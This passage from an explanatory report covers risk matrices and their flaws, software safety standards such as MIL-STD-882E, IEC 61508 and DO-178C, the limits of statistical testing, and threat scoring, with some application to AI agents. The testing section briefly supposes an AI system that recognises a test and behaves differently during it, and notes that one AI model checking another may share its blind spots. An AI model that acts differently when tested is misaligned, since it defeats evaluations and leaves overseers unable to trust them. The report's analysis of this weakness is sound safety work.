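The highest risk in any green cell is 0.4 and the lowest in any red cell is 0.48, so every red hazard has a higher risk than every green one. But every hazard with a likelihood below 40% is green, however severe. The mixing tank, with an 18% chance of killing someone over 40 years, would be green. Cox's conditions ensure the colours are in a sensible order, but they don't establish that a green risk is low enough to accept.

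Some regulators, such as the Dutch, give disasters more weight than they would get under expected loss. Using such a standard would move the lines of equal risk, but they would still slope downwards, so red and green cells still couldn't share an edge.

### Very different risks in the same cell

*Range compression* is Cox's term for giving identical ratings to very different risks. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a conference paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an example from the oil industry. Any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6, so a loss of about $50 billion, on the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout, gets the same score as a loss 2,500 times smaller.

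Because of range compression, a matrix can't rank many pairs of hazards. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%. The well-coloured 5 × 5 matrix above does little better. It has 17 green cells and 3 red ones, so if hazards were spread evenly over the grid, only about 16% of pairs would have one green hazard and one red. In every other pair, the colours match or belong to ranges that overlap.

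Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also examined how the oil industry uses matrices. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They narrowed these to 30 by excluding papers from before 2000, keeping only those that both recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one in use, and removing repeated examples. In most of the 30, the colours were logically inconsistent, and some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. The sample shows what engineers published as good practice, but not how often a company made a worse decision as a result.

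### Multiplying ranks

Krisper points out that ranks only put categories in order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. People who would hesitate to multiply "high" by "moderate" readily multiply 3 by 2 once numbers replace the words.

If ranks only show order, any set of numbers in the same order should work equally well. The next table tests this with hazard A and a hazard C (likelihood 0.9, severity 0.15).

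| Numbers for the five ranks, from least to most serious | A | C | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 16 × 1 = 16 | C |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (so a low score is worse) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | C |

The order of the two hazards depends entirely on how the designer numbered the ranks. Five of the 30 oil industry papers numbered them downwards, as in the last row, and the other 25 upwards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the categories and found that a small change could greatly alter the order of priorities, except when the consequence scores ran upwards.

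Multiplying ranks causes a more systematic error when each category covers values ten times those of the category below, as is often the case for rare events. A hazard with the lowest likelihood and the highest severity scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a hazard in the middle of both scales scores 3 × 3 = 9. Their typical risks are equal, because the first is a hundred times as severe but a hundredth as likely. A hazard that scores 2 × 3 = 6 has only a tenth of that risk, but it ranks above the rare catastrophe. Multiplying ranks therefore overstates the risk of middling hazards relative to rare, extremely severe ones.

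Krisper also describes a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane scores 4 × 1 = 4, so the car looks worse. Krisper puts the car's leakage at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is 26 litres a year. The plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times as much, so the ranking error is larger than Krisper claims.

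### When severe events are rare

These errors are more likely when likelihood and severity are *negatively correlated*, meaning that one tends to fall as the other rises. Hazards usually follow this pattern. Plants, for example, tend to have many small mishaps and few deadly ones, partly because operators have already worked hardest to prevent the deadly ones. Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" in such cases, giving worse results than choosing at random.

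A matrix with two categories on each axis shows how this can happen. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and values above 0.5 count as high. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both values are low and medium risk if one is high.

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Quantitative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
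| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every medium-rated hazard on this line has a lower quantitative risk than every low-rated one. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium-rated and a low-rated hazard would always pick the smaller risk, whereas one who tossed a coin would pick the larger risk half the time.

Real hazards don't lie on such a neat line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the claim in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996, gave each infection a severity score between 10 and 100,000, and placed it in a matrix adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more frequent infections were always less severe.

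The matrix ranked the real infections better than Cox's argument might suggest. All those rated medium had a higher calculated risk than those rated low. The only reversals involved four artificial hazards, which the researchers generated from a curve fitted to the data because the real hazards left part of the matrix empty. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common and mostly harmless virus with a calculated risk of 3 was rated low. Range compression was severe, since risks in the low category varied from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

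Vatanpour and colleagues calculate "true" risk by multiplying severity by frequency, but the severity scores also depend on judgement. HIV has a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, so its risk is 0.1. Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, has a severity of 100, so its risk is 90. A doctor who thought HIV was a million times worse than Epstein-Barr, rather than a thousand, would reverse that order. The study could therefore test whether the matrix agreed with the formula, but not whether the formula gave the right priorities.

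### Splitting one hazard into ten

A plant can also make a risk look acceptable by splitting it into several entries. Suppose the manager accepts any fatal hazard with a yearly chance below 1 in 5,000. One assessor enters "agitator starts with the technician inside" on the worksheet, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, so the job isn't allowed. Another assessor instead lists ten causes, such as a timer, the button in the control room and a lock on the wrong motor, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The job may now go ahead because each entry is below the limit, even though the total chance is still about 1 in 1,000.

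The technician's risk hasn't changed. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a death is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰, which is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000. Neither assessor has cheated, and the more detailed worksheet is more useful for finding controls. The manager's mistake is comparing each line with the limit separately.

A matrix can't correct this. An international standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists as one of the method's limitations that nobody can define how many low risks make a medium one. Someone has to either estimate the technician's total risk and compare it with the limit, or divide the limit among the lines in advance, as aviation regulators did when they assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. If the limit were divided among ten causes, each would have to be below 1 in 50,000, and all ten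 lines would fail.

For the same reason, one matrix doesn't suit every site in a company. A rating that is acceptable for each of a plant's five hazards may allow far too much total risk at a refinery with 500. Primatech (2015), a process safety consultancy, recommends calibrating a separate matrix for each facility and process. It also recommends separate matrices for risk to individuals and risk to groups, since a company could meet a limit on total deaths while exposing one worker to most of the danger.

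### Proposed repairs

Adding cells to a matrix makes its ranking errors smaller, but neighbouring cells still contain overlapping risks, and assessors have to make finer distinctions than their evidence may support. *The risk matrix approach*, a paper on writing medical guidelines, describes choosing a 5 × 5 matrix over a less detailed one to improve resolution.

Logarithmic scales are a better repair. Each category on such a scale covers values a fixed number of times larger than those in the category below, for example 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine proposed these scales in 2012 to deal with range compression. They also make it reasonable to *add* ranks, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. The results below assume that every category covers a factor of ten on both axes.

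| Difference between two hazards' totals | What the totals establish |
|---|---|
| 0 | Either risk could be the larger, by a factor of up to 100 |
| 1 | The hazard with the lower total could still have up to ten times the risk |
| 2 or more | The hazard with the higher total has the higher risk |

This gives engineers a near-guarantee, but only if every category has an upper and a lower bound. The top severity category usually has no upper bound. If "catastrophic" means one or more deaths, the totals can't correctly rank a hazard that would kill one person against one that would kill a thousand.

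Carmakers already add ranks under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. The total of the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability determines how strict the development process must be, with totals from 7 to 10 requiring four increasingly strict safety levels. Krisper still criticizes this method because the exposure categories have vague boundaries. One covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. Choosing between them can change the required level. Krisper says that dropping from the strictest level to the one below can halve the development effort, so an engineer under pressure to save money has a reason to choose the lower category.

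Logarithmic scales are also harder to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary ones. The paper also reports two online experiments on flood risks with 2,699 UK adults. The experiments used likelihood categories that increased about fivefold at each step, as in the government's National Risk Register.

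In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the risks either in a short text or in one of three matrices. They answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures reduced a likelihood more. Those who read the text averaged 7.21 correct answers and those who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60, a difference too small to rule out chance. Those who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement on the text.

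In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, Sutherland and colleagues found a much simpler improvement. They labelled the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for half the participants and 1 to 5 for the rest. The average score was 10.39 with the geometric labels and 7.61 with the ordinary ones. The improvement remained when they left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio directly from the labels. It didn't depend on the grid either. When the explanation of the categories was in a separate key, people who read text with the geometric labels scored 10.91, slightly more than those who saw a standard matrix with the same labels.

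These were members of the public, and most had little or no experience of matrices. The questions mostly tested whether they understood the information, not whether a safety manager would make better decisions with a matrix. Evidence on decisions is much weaker. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports from more than 11,000 hazard reviews that using a matrix hindered brainstorming and didn't improve the judgement of a competent team. It estimates that such a team could benefit from a matrix, or a similar scoring method, in at most 5% of its judgements. This is the consultancy's account of its own work, so the findings still need to be tested in a proper trial.

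Duijm's 2015 review, *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices*, also discusses how scores should relate to the scaling of the categories and how to combine several accident scenarios. A designer who has numerical estimates can avoid categories by plotting each hazard as a point on continuous logarithmic axes. The plot would correctly show B as slightly riskier than A, and a bar through each point could show how uncertain the estimate is.

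### Screening and communication

The critics' case is weakest when a team has many hazards and must decide which to examine first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for bringing the main sources of risk to senior managers' attention without overwhelming them with lesser ones. Fatal hazards and minor nuisances usually differ by far more than the width of a cell, so a matrix with sensible scales will separate them. The main danger is that a team drops a serious hazard from the list because it looks unlikely. It is safer to examine every hazard that could kill, whatever colour the matrix gives it, which is close to how the 1977 military standard treated severity in early design.

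Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, says the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. An assessor who has to place the agitator in a cell must explain how it could start, and a technician can then object that the lockout point is on another floor. This discussion can help even if the matrix ranks hazards wrongly, provided people treat the rating as open to challenge. Talbot also warns that users who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

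### Allocating money

A risk matrix's ratings are a poor basis for a budget because they don't show what each safety measure costs or how well it works. Suppose a plant has £100,000 to spend. One hazard is rated High and has an expected loss of £200,000 a year, but the only available measure would use the whole budget and cut the loss by 10%, saving £20,000 a year. Two other hazards are rated Medium, with expected losses of £50,000 a year each. A £50,000 measure for each would cut its loss by 90%, saving £90,000 a year in total. A manager who starts with the High hazard would therefore save less than a quarter as much as one who treats the two Medium hazards.

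Scoring by category can also reward a small reduction in risk more than a large one. Reducing a likelihood from 0.41 to 0.39 lowers its rank from 3 to 2 and cuts the score by a third, while reducing it from 0.59 to 0.41 leaves the score unchanged. A manager whose bonus depended on the number of red cells would have an incentive to spend money on hazards just above a boundary.

Cox concludes that organisations can't allocate resources effectively based on a risk matrix's categories. A plant deciding how to spend money needs estimates of the losses themselves, even rough ones.

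### Accepting a rare catastrophe

Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of Risk Assessment Matrixes*, lists deciding whether to accept residual risk as one use of matrices. When the hazard is catastrophic, this use combines several of the faults described above. The top severity category may have no upper bound, the lowest likelihood category may run from one in a million down to almost zero, and many hazards that are acceptable separately may add up to an unacceptable total that the matrix doesn't show.

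Assessors also have to choose one cell, however unsure they are. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in a million, but sees a 10% chance that the plant's safety analysis is mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The assessor would probably choose the cell for 1 in a million. The weighted average is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. That doubt should dominate the decision, but a matrix has nowhere to record it.

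Jensen notes that nuclear power, aviation, space travel and similar industries use probabilistic risk assessment because they need accurate probabilities. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with quantitative methods wherever possible. In Krisper's method, experts estimate a range for each factor and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges. The results form a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of loss, and the organisation compares it with a curve of the losses it will tolerate. The method shows the uncertainty in the estimates and can give extra weight to very large losses.

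Krisper's research group was developing a tool of this kind, so Krisper had a stake in the recommendation. But Krisper acknowledges that experts can leave an important cause out of a quantitative model as easily as out of a matrix, and that if an accident is expected once in thousands of years, nobody will learn from experience whether the estimate was right.

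## How safety standards treat software whose failure rate cannot be measured

Suppose the plant replaces the agitator's start button with a computer program that runs the mixing cycle. An assessor can estimate how often an ordinary switch fails from the records of thousands of similar switches. The new program has no such records, and a year without trouble would show little about its failure rate. Engineers who certify weapons and aircraft have faced this problem for decades. Most of their standards replace the likelihood score for software with rules on how carefully developers must build and test it.

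### Why likelihood is a weak score for software

A switch fails because its contacts wear, a spring breaks or damp gets in. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli point out that none of this happens to software. A fault in a program is a design fault, present from the first day until someone removes it. When it causes a failure is random only because the inputs are. If the agitator program goes wrong only when an operator cancels a cycle during a dip in the power supply, its failure rate is the rate at which that combination occurs. A plant with a steadier supply would measure a lower rate for the same program.

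Engineers also usually can't allow for the unknown in software by building in a margin, as they do with physical structures. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so a builder can make it stronger than the expected load requires. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software usually has no equivalent of load. A program can be right on one input and wrong on a nearly identical one.

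A program's past versions are also a poor guide to its reliability. Using an old program's good record as evidence for a new one requires showing that the two are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and they cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on any input, so one version's record is even weaker evidence about the next.

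The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E calls estimating the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" and says the estimate cannot be based on past records.

### The military method for software

The Department of Defense therefore uses a matrix that combines severity with the amount of control the software has. The severity categories are the same four used for any other hazard. The assessor then chooses one of five control categories, which the next table illustrates with programs the plant might install at the tank.

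| Control category | What the software does | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned safeguard able to step in | Starts the agitator by itself |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, but independent safeguards have time to act; or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | Runs the ventilation fan, with a separate gas detector that can restart it |
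| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requests a start, which an operator must confirm and two hatch switches can block |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Suggests which day to clean |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information | Counts batches for the accounts |

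A second table turns severity and control into a *software criticality index*, in which 1 is the most demanding level.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work that the programme must do before anyone assesses the software's contribution to risk. The Department of Defense states that the index is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like a risk matrix.

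| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

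The program that starts the agitator by itself could kill the technician, so its index is 1. If the team never analyses the code, it must record a High risk. The program manager must then decide, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for someone to accept the High risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software, whereas an assessor using an ordinary risk matrix might rate a switch failure "remote" with no evidence.

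### Where an AI agent and an AI adviser fit

An *AI agent* with tool access can take actions, such as running programs or operating equipment, as well as answer questions. If the plant let an agent start the agitator and no safeguard could stop it in time, the agent would be in category 1, and the index would be 1 because someone could die. If an operator had to confirm each command and several independent safeguards could block it, the agent would be in category 3, with an index of 2. But an operator who confirms hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them, which would leave the plant with less protection than the category implies.

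The category of an AI system that only gives advice depends partly on whether people have another source of information. A system that suggests a cleaning day belongs in category 4, and its index would be 3 even if the hazard could kill. If the system reports that the air in the tank is safe to breathe, and nobody checks the air in any other way, a wrong answer could be fatal. Category 2 is then the closest fit, since it covers displays whose failure would allow an accident. The index is 1, so an advisory system can need as much scrutiny as one that acts on its own.

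The categories fit less well when an agent works entirely on computers, because the Department of Defense defines them by control over hardware. An assessor would have to extend them to an agent that edits software or moves money. The severity scale needs no such change, since a loss of $10 million or more counts as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. In aircraft certification, *failure* includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. An agent that completes its task but also deletes a database has failed in this sense.

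A bigger difficulty is doing the required analysis. For index 1, engineers must analyse the code, but a large AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, so engineers learn little about what the model will do by reading the code that runs it. Analysing requirements is also hard, because nobody has written a complete list of correct answers for a general-purpose assistant. A developer who applied the method literally might have to record many AI agents as High risk, however much testing it had done.

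The Department of Defense also wants the control category reviewed when a programme connects old software to a wider group of systems. By the same logic, a developer that gave an existing model access to email or a bank account would need to classify it again, even if the model had not changed.

### Safety integrity levels and aviation's assurance levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, keeps a numerical target for each *safety function*, such as cutting power to a machine's agitator whenever the hatch is open. Engineers compare the risk without the function to the risk they will tolerate, and the gap determines which of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) the function must meet.

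| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

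Before any improvements, the tank has a 1 in 200 chance of killing its technician each year. Lowering that to 1 in 100,000 would require the power cut-off to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it could fail at most once in every 500 times it was needed, which is SIL 2.

For a relay or a sensor, engineers can use the failure rates of its parts to calculate whether it meets the target. For software, the standard lists development and testing practices that become stricter as the SIL rises. It also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard itself describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way.

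Aviation gives airborne software an assurance level rather than a numerical failure-rate target. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. DASA, which regulates Australian military aviation, matches the level to the worst credible failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. The main guidance is DO-178C, a 2011 document that lists what developers must do at each level. It isn't compulsory in Europe, where EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. Because neither method has a failure rate, the regulator has to judge equivalence by comparing their practices.

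Standards take this approach because there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains. The committee behind an earlier edition of the guidance looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors and found none it could trust, according to a passage Littlewood and Strigini quote. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours excludes software faults. An aircraft can therefore formally meet the limit without anyone estimating how often its software might cause a crash.

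### Whether careful development demonstrates a failure rate

Critics object that a record of careful work doesn't show how often the product will fail. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their earlier summary of aviation's position, which some people called a caricature: regulators require a very low failure probability, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

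Their argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a company has used the same development method for *n* products and all of them reached the required reliability. If the company knew nothing beforehand about the method's chance of success, the probability that the next product will also succeed is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the next product also succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance that it falls short is far too high if a shortfall could bring down an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new product is similar to the previous ones.

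Careful development can produce reliable software. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were from using a great many of them, not from inspecting the development process.

Two decades after the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a system's SIL practices show about its actual reliability. Nobody was collecting basic evidence either, such as how often a property that engineers had mathematically "proved" turned out to be false. They also argue that good practice, by finding and removing faults, makes it more likely that none are left, but doesn't show how often the program will fail if one remains.

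Some engineers reply that failure probabilities for design faults are a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion" and that demanding them wastes resources. This is a fair warning about made-up numbers, but calling one set of practices safer than another means claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural way to settle such a claim.

Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, and may therefore fail to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

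### What a run of clean tests shows

Testing does give direct evidence about a failure rate, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

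Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Ten thousand clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million clean runs. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

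The "95%" describes the test, not the program. If the program's true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, about one test in 20 would still show no failures. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion for someone who starts with no opinion about the program. After it has run for some period without failure, such as 1,000 hours, that person should give it only a 50% chance of running as long again without failing.

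Both results depend on tests that resemble real use. If the plant tests its agitator program only with a steady power supply, 3 million clean runs provide no evidence of how the program will behave during a power dip. The tester must also recognise every failure. If the check on each run misses one failure in five, the limit rises only from 3 ÷ *n* to 3.75 ÷ *n*, but if the check always misses one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it. The calculation is invalid if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

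### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Aircraft and nuclear plants need failure rates so low that the tests required to confirm them would be impractically long. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run it for about 10 billion hours, on average, to see a single failure.

| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
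|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Repairing a program after each failure and predicting its reliability from the trend is too slow to show that it meets the flight requirement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

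Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict.

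A year of testing might not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. In a year, or 8,760 hours, testers would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A developer that uses one AI model to check another has the same problem, since both models may miss the same things.

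Testing can still be practical for some very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 16 days for the same requirement if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. An AI developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so 3 million test conversations may be feasible. Choosing realistic conversations and judging the answers correctly then becomes the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same shift in conventional software, where cheaper computers made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results then limited what engineers could claim. They argue that this limit differs between programs, because a short program that shuts down a reactor is much easier to examine than an air traffic control network.

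### A small failure rate at a large scale

How low a failure rate needs to be depends on how much people use the system. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a rate of one failure per billion flight hours means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The 10% figure implies that the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in total.

AI systems can reach such numbers quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each user had one conversation a week, they would have 100 million conversations in about 14 hours. A failure rate of one in a million conversations would produce 1,200 failures a week, or about seven an hour.

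| Failure rate per conversation | Failures a week | Clean tests needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 | 3.6 billion |

In the last row, the developer would need as many failure-free test conversations as all its users have in three weeks. To show that a system will average no more than one failure over a given number of uses, a developer needs about three times that many failure-free trials, whatever the number.

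Seven failures an hour would be a nuisance if they were rude answers, but a disaster if they led to deaths. Scale also changes the result in the military risk matrix, as it did for the company with 100 tanks. A catastrophic failure with a rate just below one in a million is a Medium risk for a single conversation but a High risk across all users, because failures would occur continuously.

### Guidance for machine learning

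International guidance on AI in safety systems is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

The same bodies are preparing a series of specifications, TS 22440, on these three uses. ISO/IEC intends the series to apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise. The series covers machine learning in particular detail and includes some discussion of how security threats affect safety. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In American defence procurement, AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* advises that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomy within the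 ordinary system safety process.

Of the three uses, a conventional safety function around the AI system offers the clearest way to avoid measuring the AI's own failure rate. If an AI agent scheduled the mixing cycles, the plant could fit a hard-wired switch that cuts the motor's power whenever the hatch is open. Engineers could test the switch and calculate its failure rate, and it would protect the technician even if the agent sent a start command while the hatch was open. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini encouraged a similar design. Under them, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safeguard.

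The method works when a simple device can recognise the dangerous state, such as an open hatch. A dangerous answer from a chatbot is harder to recognise, because the same chemical instructions may help one reader clean a tank and another poison someone. A filter that can tell these uses apart has to interpret language and context, so it is likely to be another AI model with an unknown failure rate.

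## Scoring threats from attackers and from systems that respond to testing

A fatal accident in the mixing tank can happen only if the agitator starts by mistake during the half hour a week when the technician is inside cleaning it. Now suppose the plant connects the agitator's controls to its office network, and someone who wants to hurt the technician gains access to them. That person can wait until the technician is inside and then start the agitator. The low chance of a mistaken start during cleaning no longer protects the technician, even though the blades and the schedule haven't changed.

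Assessors use a *threat matrix* to score sources of harm that act deliberately or adapt. The likelihood score depends on equipment and exposure, as in a hazard matrix, but also on what the attacker wants and has found out about the defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, with an attacker who studies the defences before choosing a target.

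Safeguards also work differently against an attacker. If two alarms each fail independently one time in 100, both will fail by accident about one time in 10,000. An attacker who knows about both will try to disable both, so multiplying the two failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor*, the US Department of Homeland Security divides the risk of terrorism into three components. The usual formula multiplies them:

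risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* is the probability that someone attacks, *vulnerability* is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and *consequence* is the loss if it succeeds. Their product is an expected loss, as in the earlier sections, but with likelihood split in two. The split is useful because different measures reduce each probability. For example, a stronger door reduces vulnerability, while arresting the attacker reduces threat.

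Threat is the hardest of the three to estimate. According to the journal, past attacks are a limited guide because attackers adapt and invent new methods.

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a well-known scheme for computer systems. The assessor lists the sources of threat, the events they could cause and the weaknesses they could exploit, then rates likelihood and impact. NIST supplies a catalogue of events, including one in which an adversary adapts its attacks after detailed surveillance. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, calls the catalogue a "giant list" that needs drastic cutting.

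The guide rates likelihood on five levels. Rolling Thunder Security, a website that summarises the guide, lists scores of 10 for an almost certain event, 8 for a highly likely one and 5 for a somewhat likely one. In a footnote quoted in FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, NIST explains that these are scores and not likelihoods in the strict sense. Assessors base them on evidence, experience and judgement about factors such as the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target.

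NIST uses a lookup table to combine two ratings, the likelihood that an attack happens and the likelihood that it succeeds. The FAIR Institute proposes different values for the table, which it calculated by multiplying the numerical ranges behind the ratings. Multiplying can lower the result considerably. For example, if an attack has a 50% chance of happening and then a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of a successful attack is 25%.

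### When the ranking defeats itself

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula's three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, that the risks it produces can't be added together, and that it ignores correlations between the inputs.

Correlation between threat and vulnerability is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose site X leaves its gate unguarded on half of all days, and attacks succeed only on those days. An assessor who rates threat and vulnerability at 0.5 each and multiplies them gets a 25% chance of a successful attack. Site Y scores 0.6 for each, which gives 36%, so Y looks worse. But if X's attackers watch the gate and come only when it is unguarded, all their attacks succeed, and the chance at X is 50%, higher than at Y.

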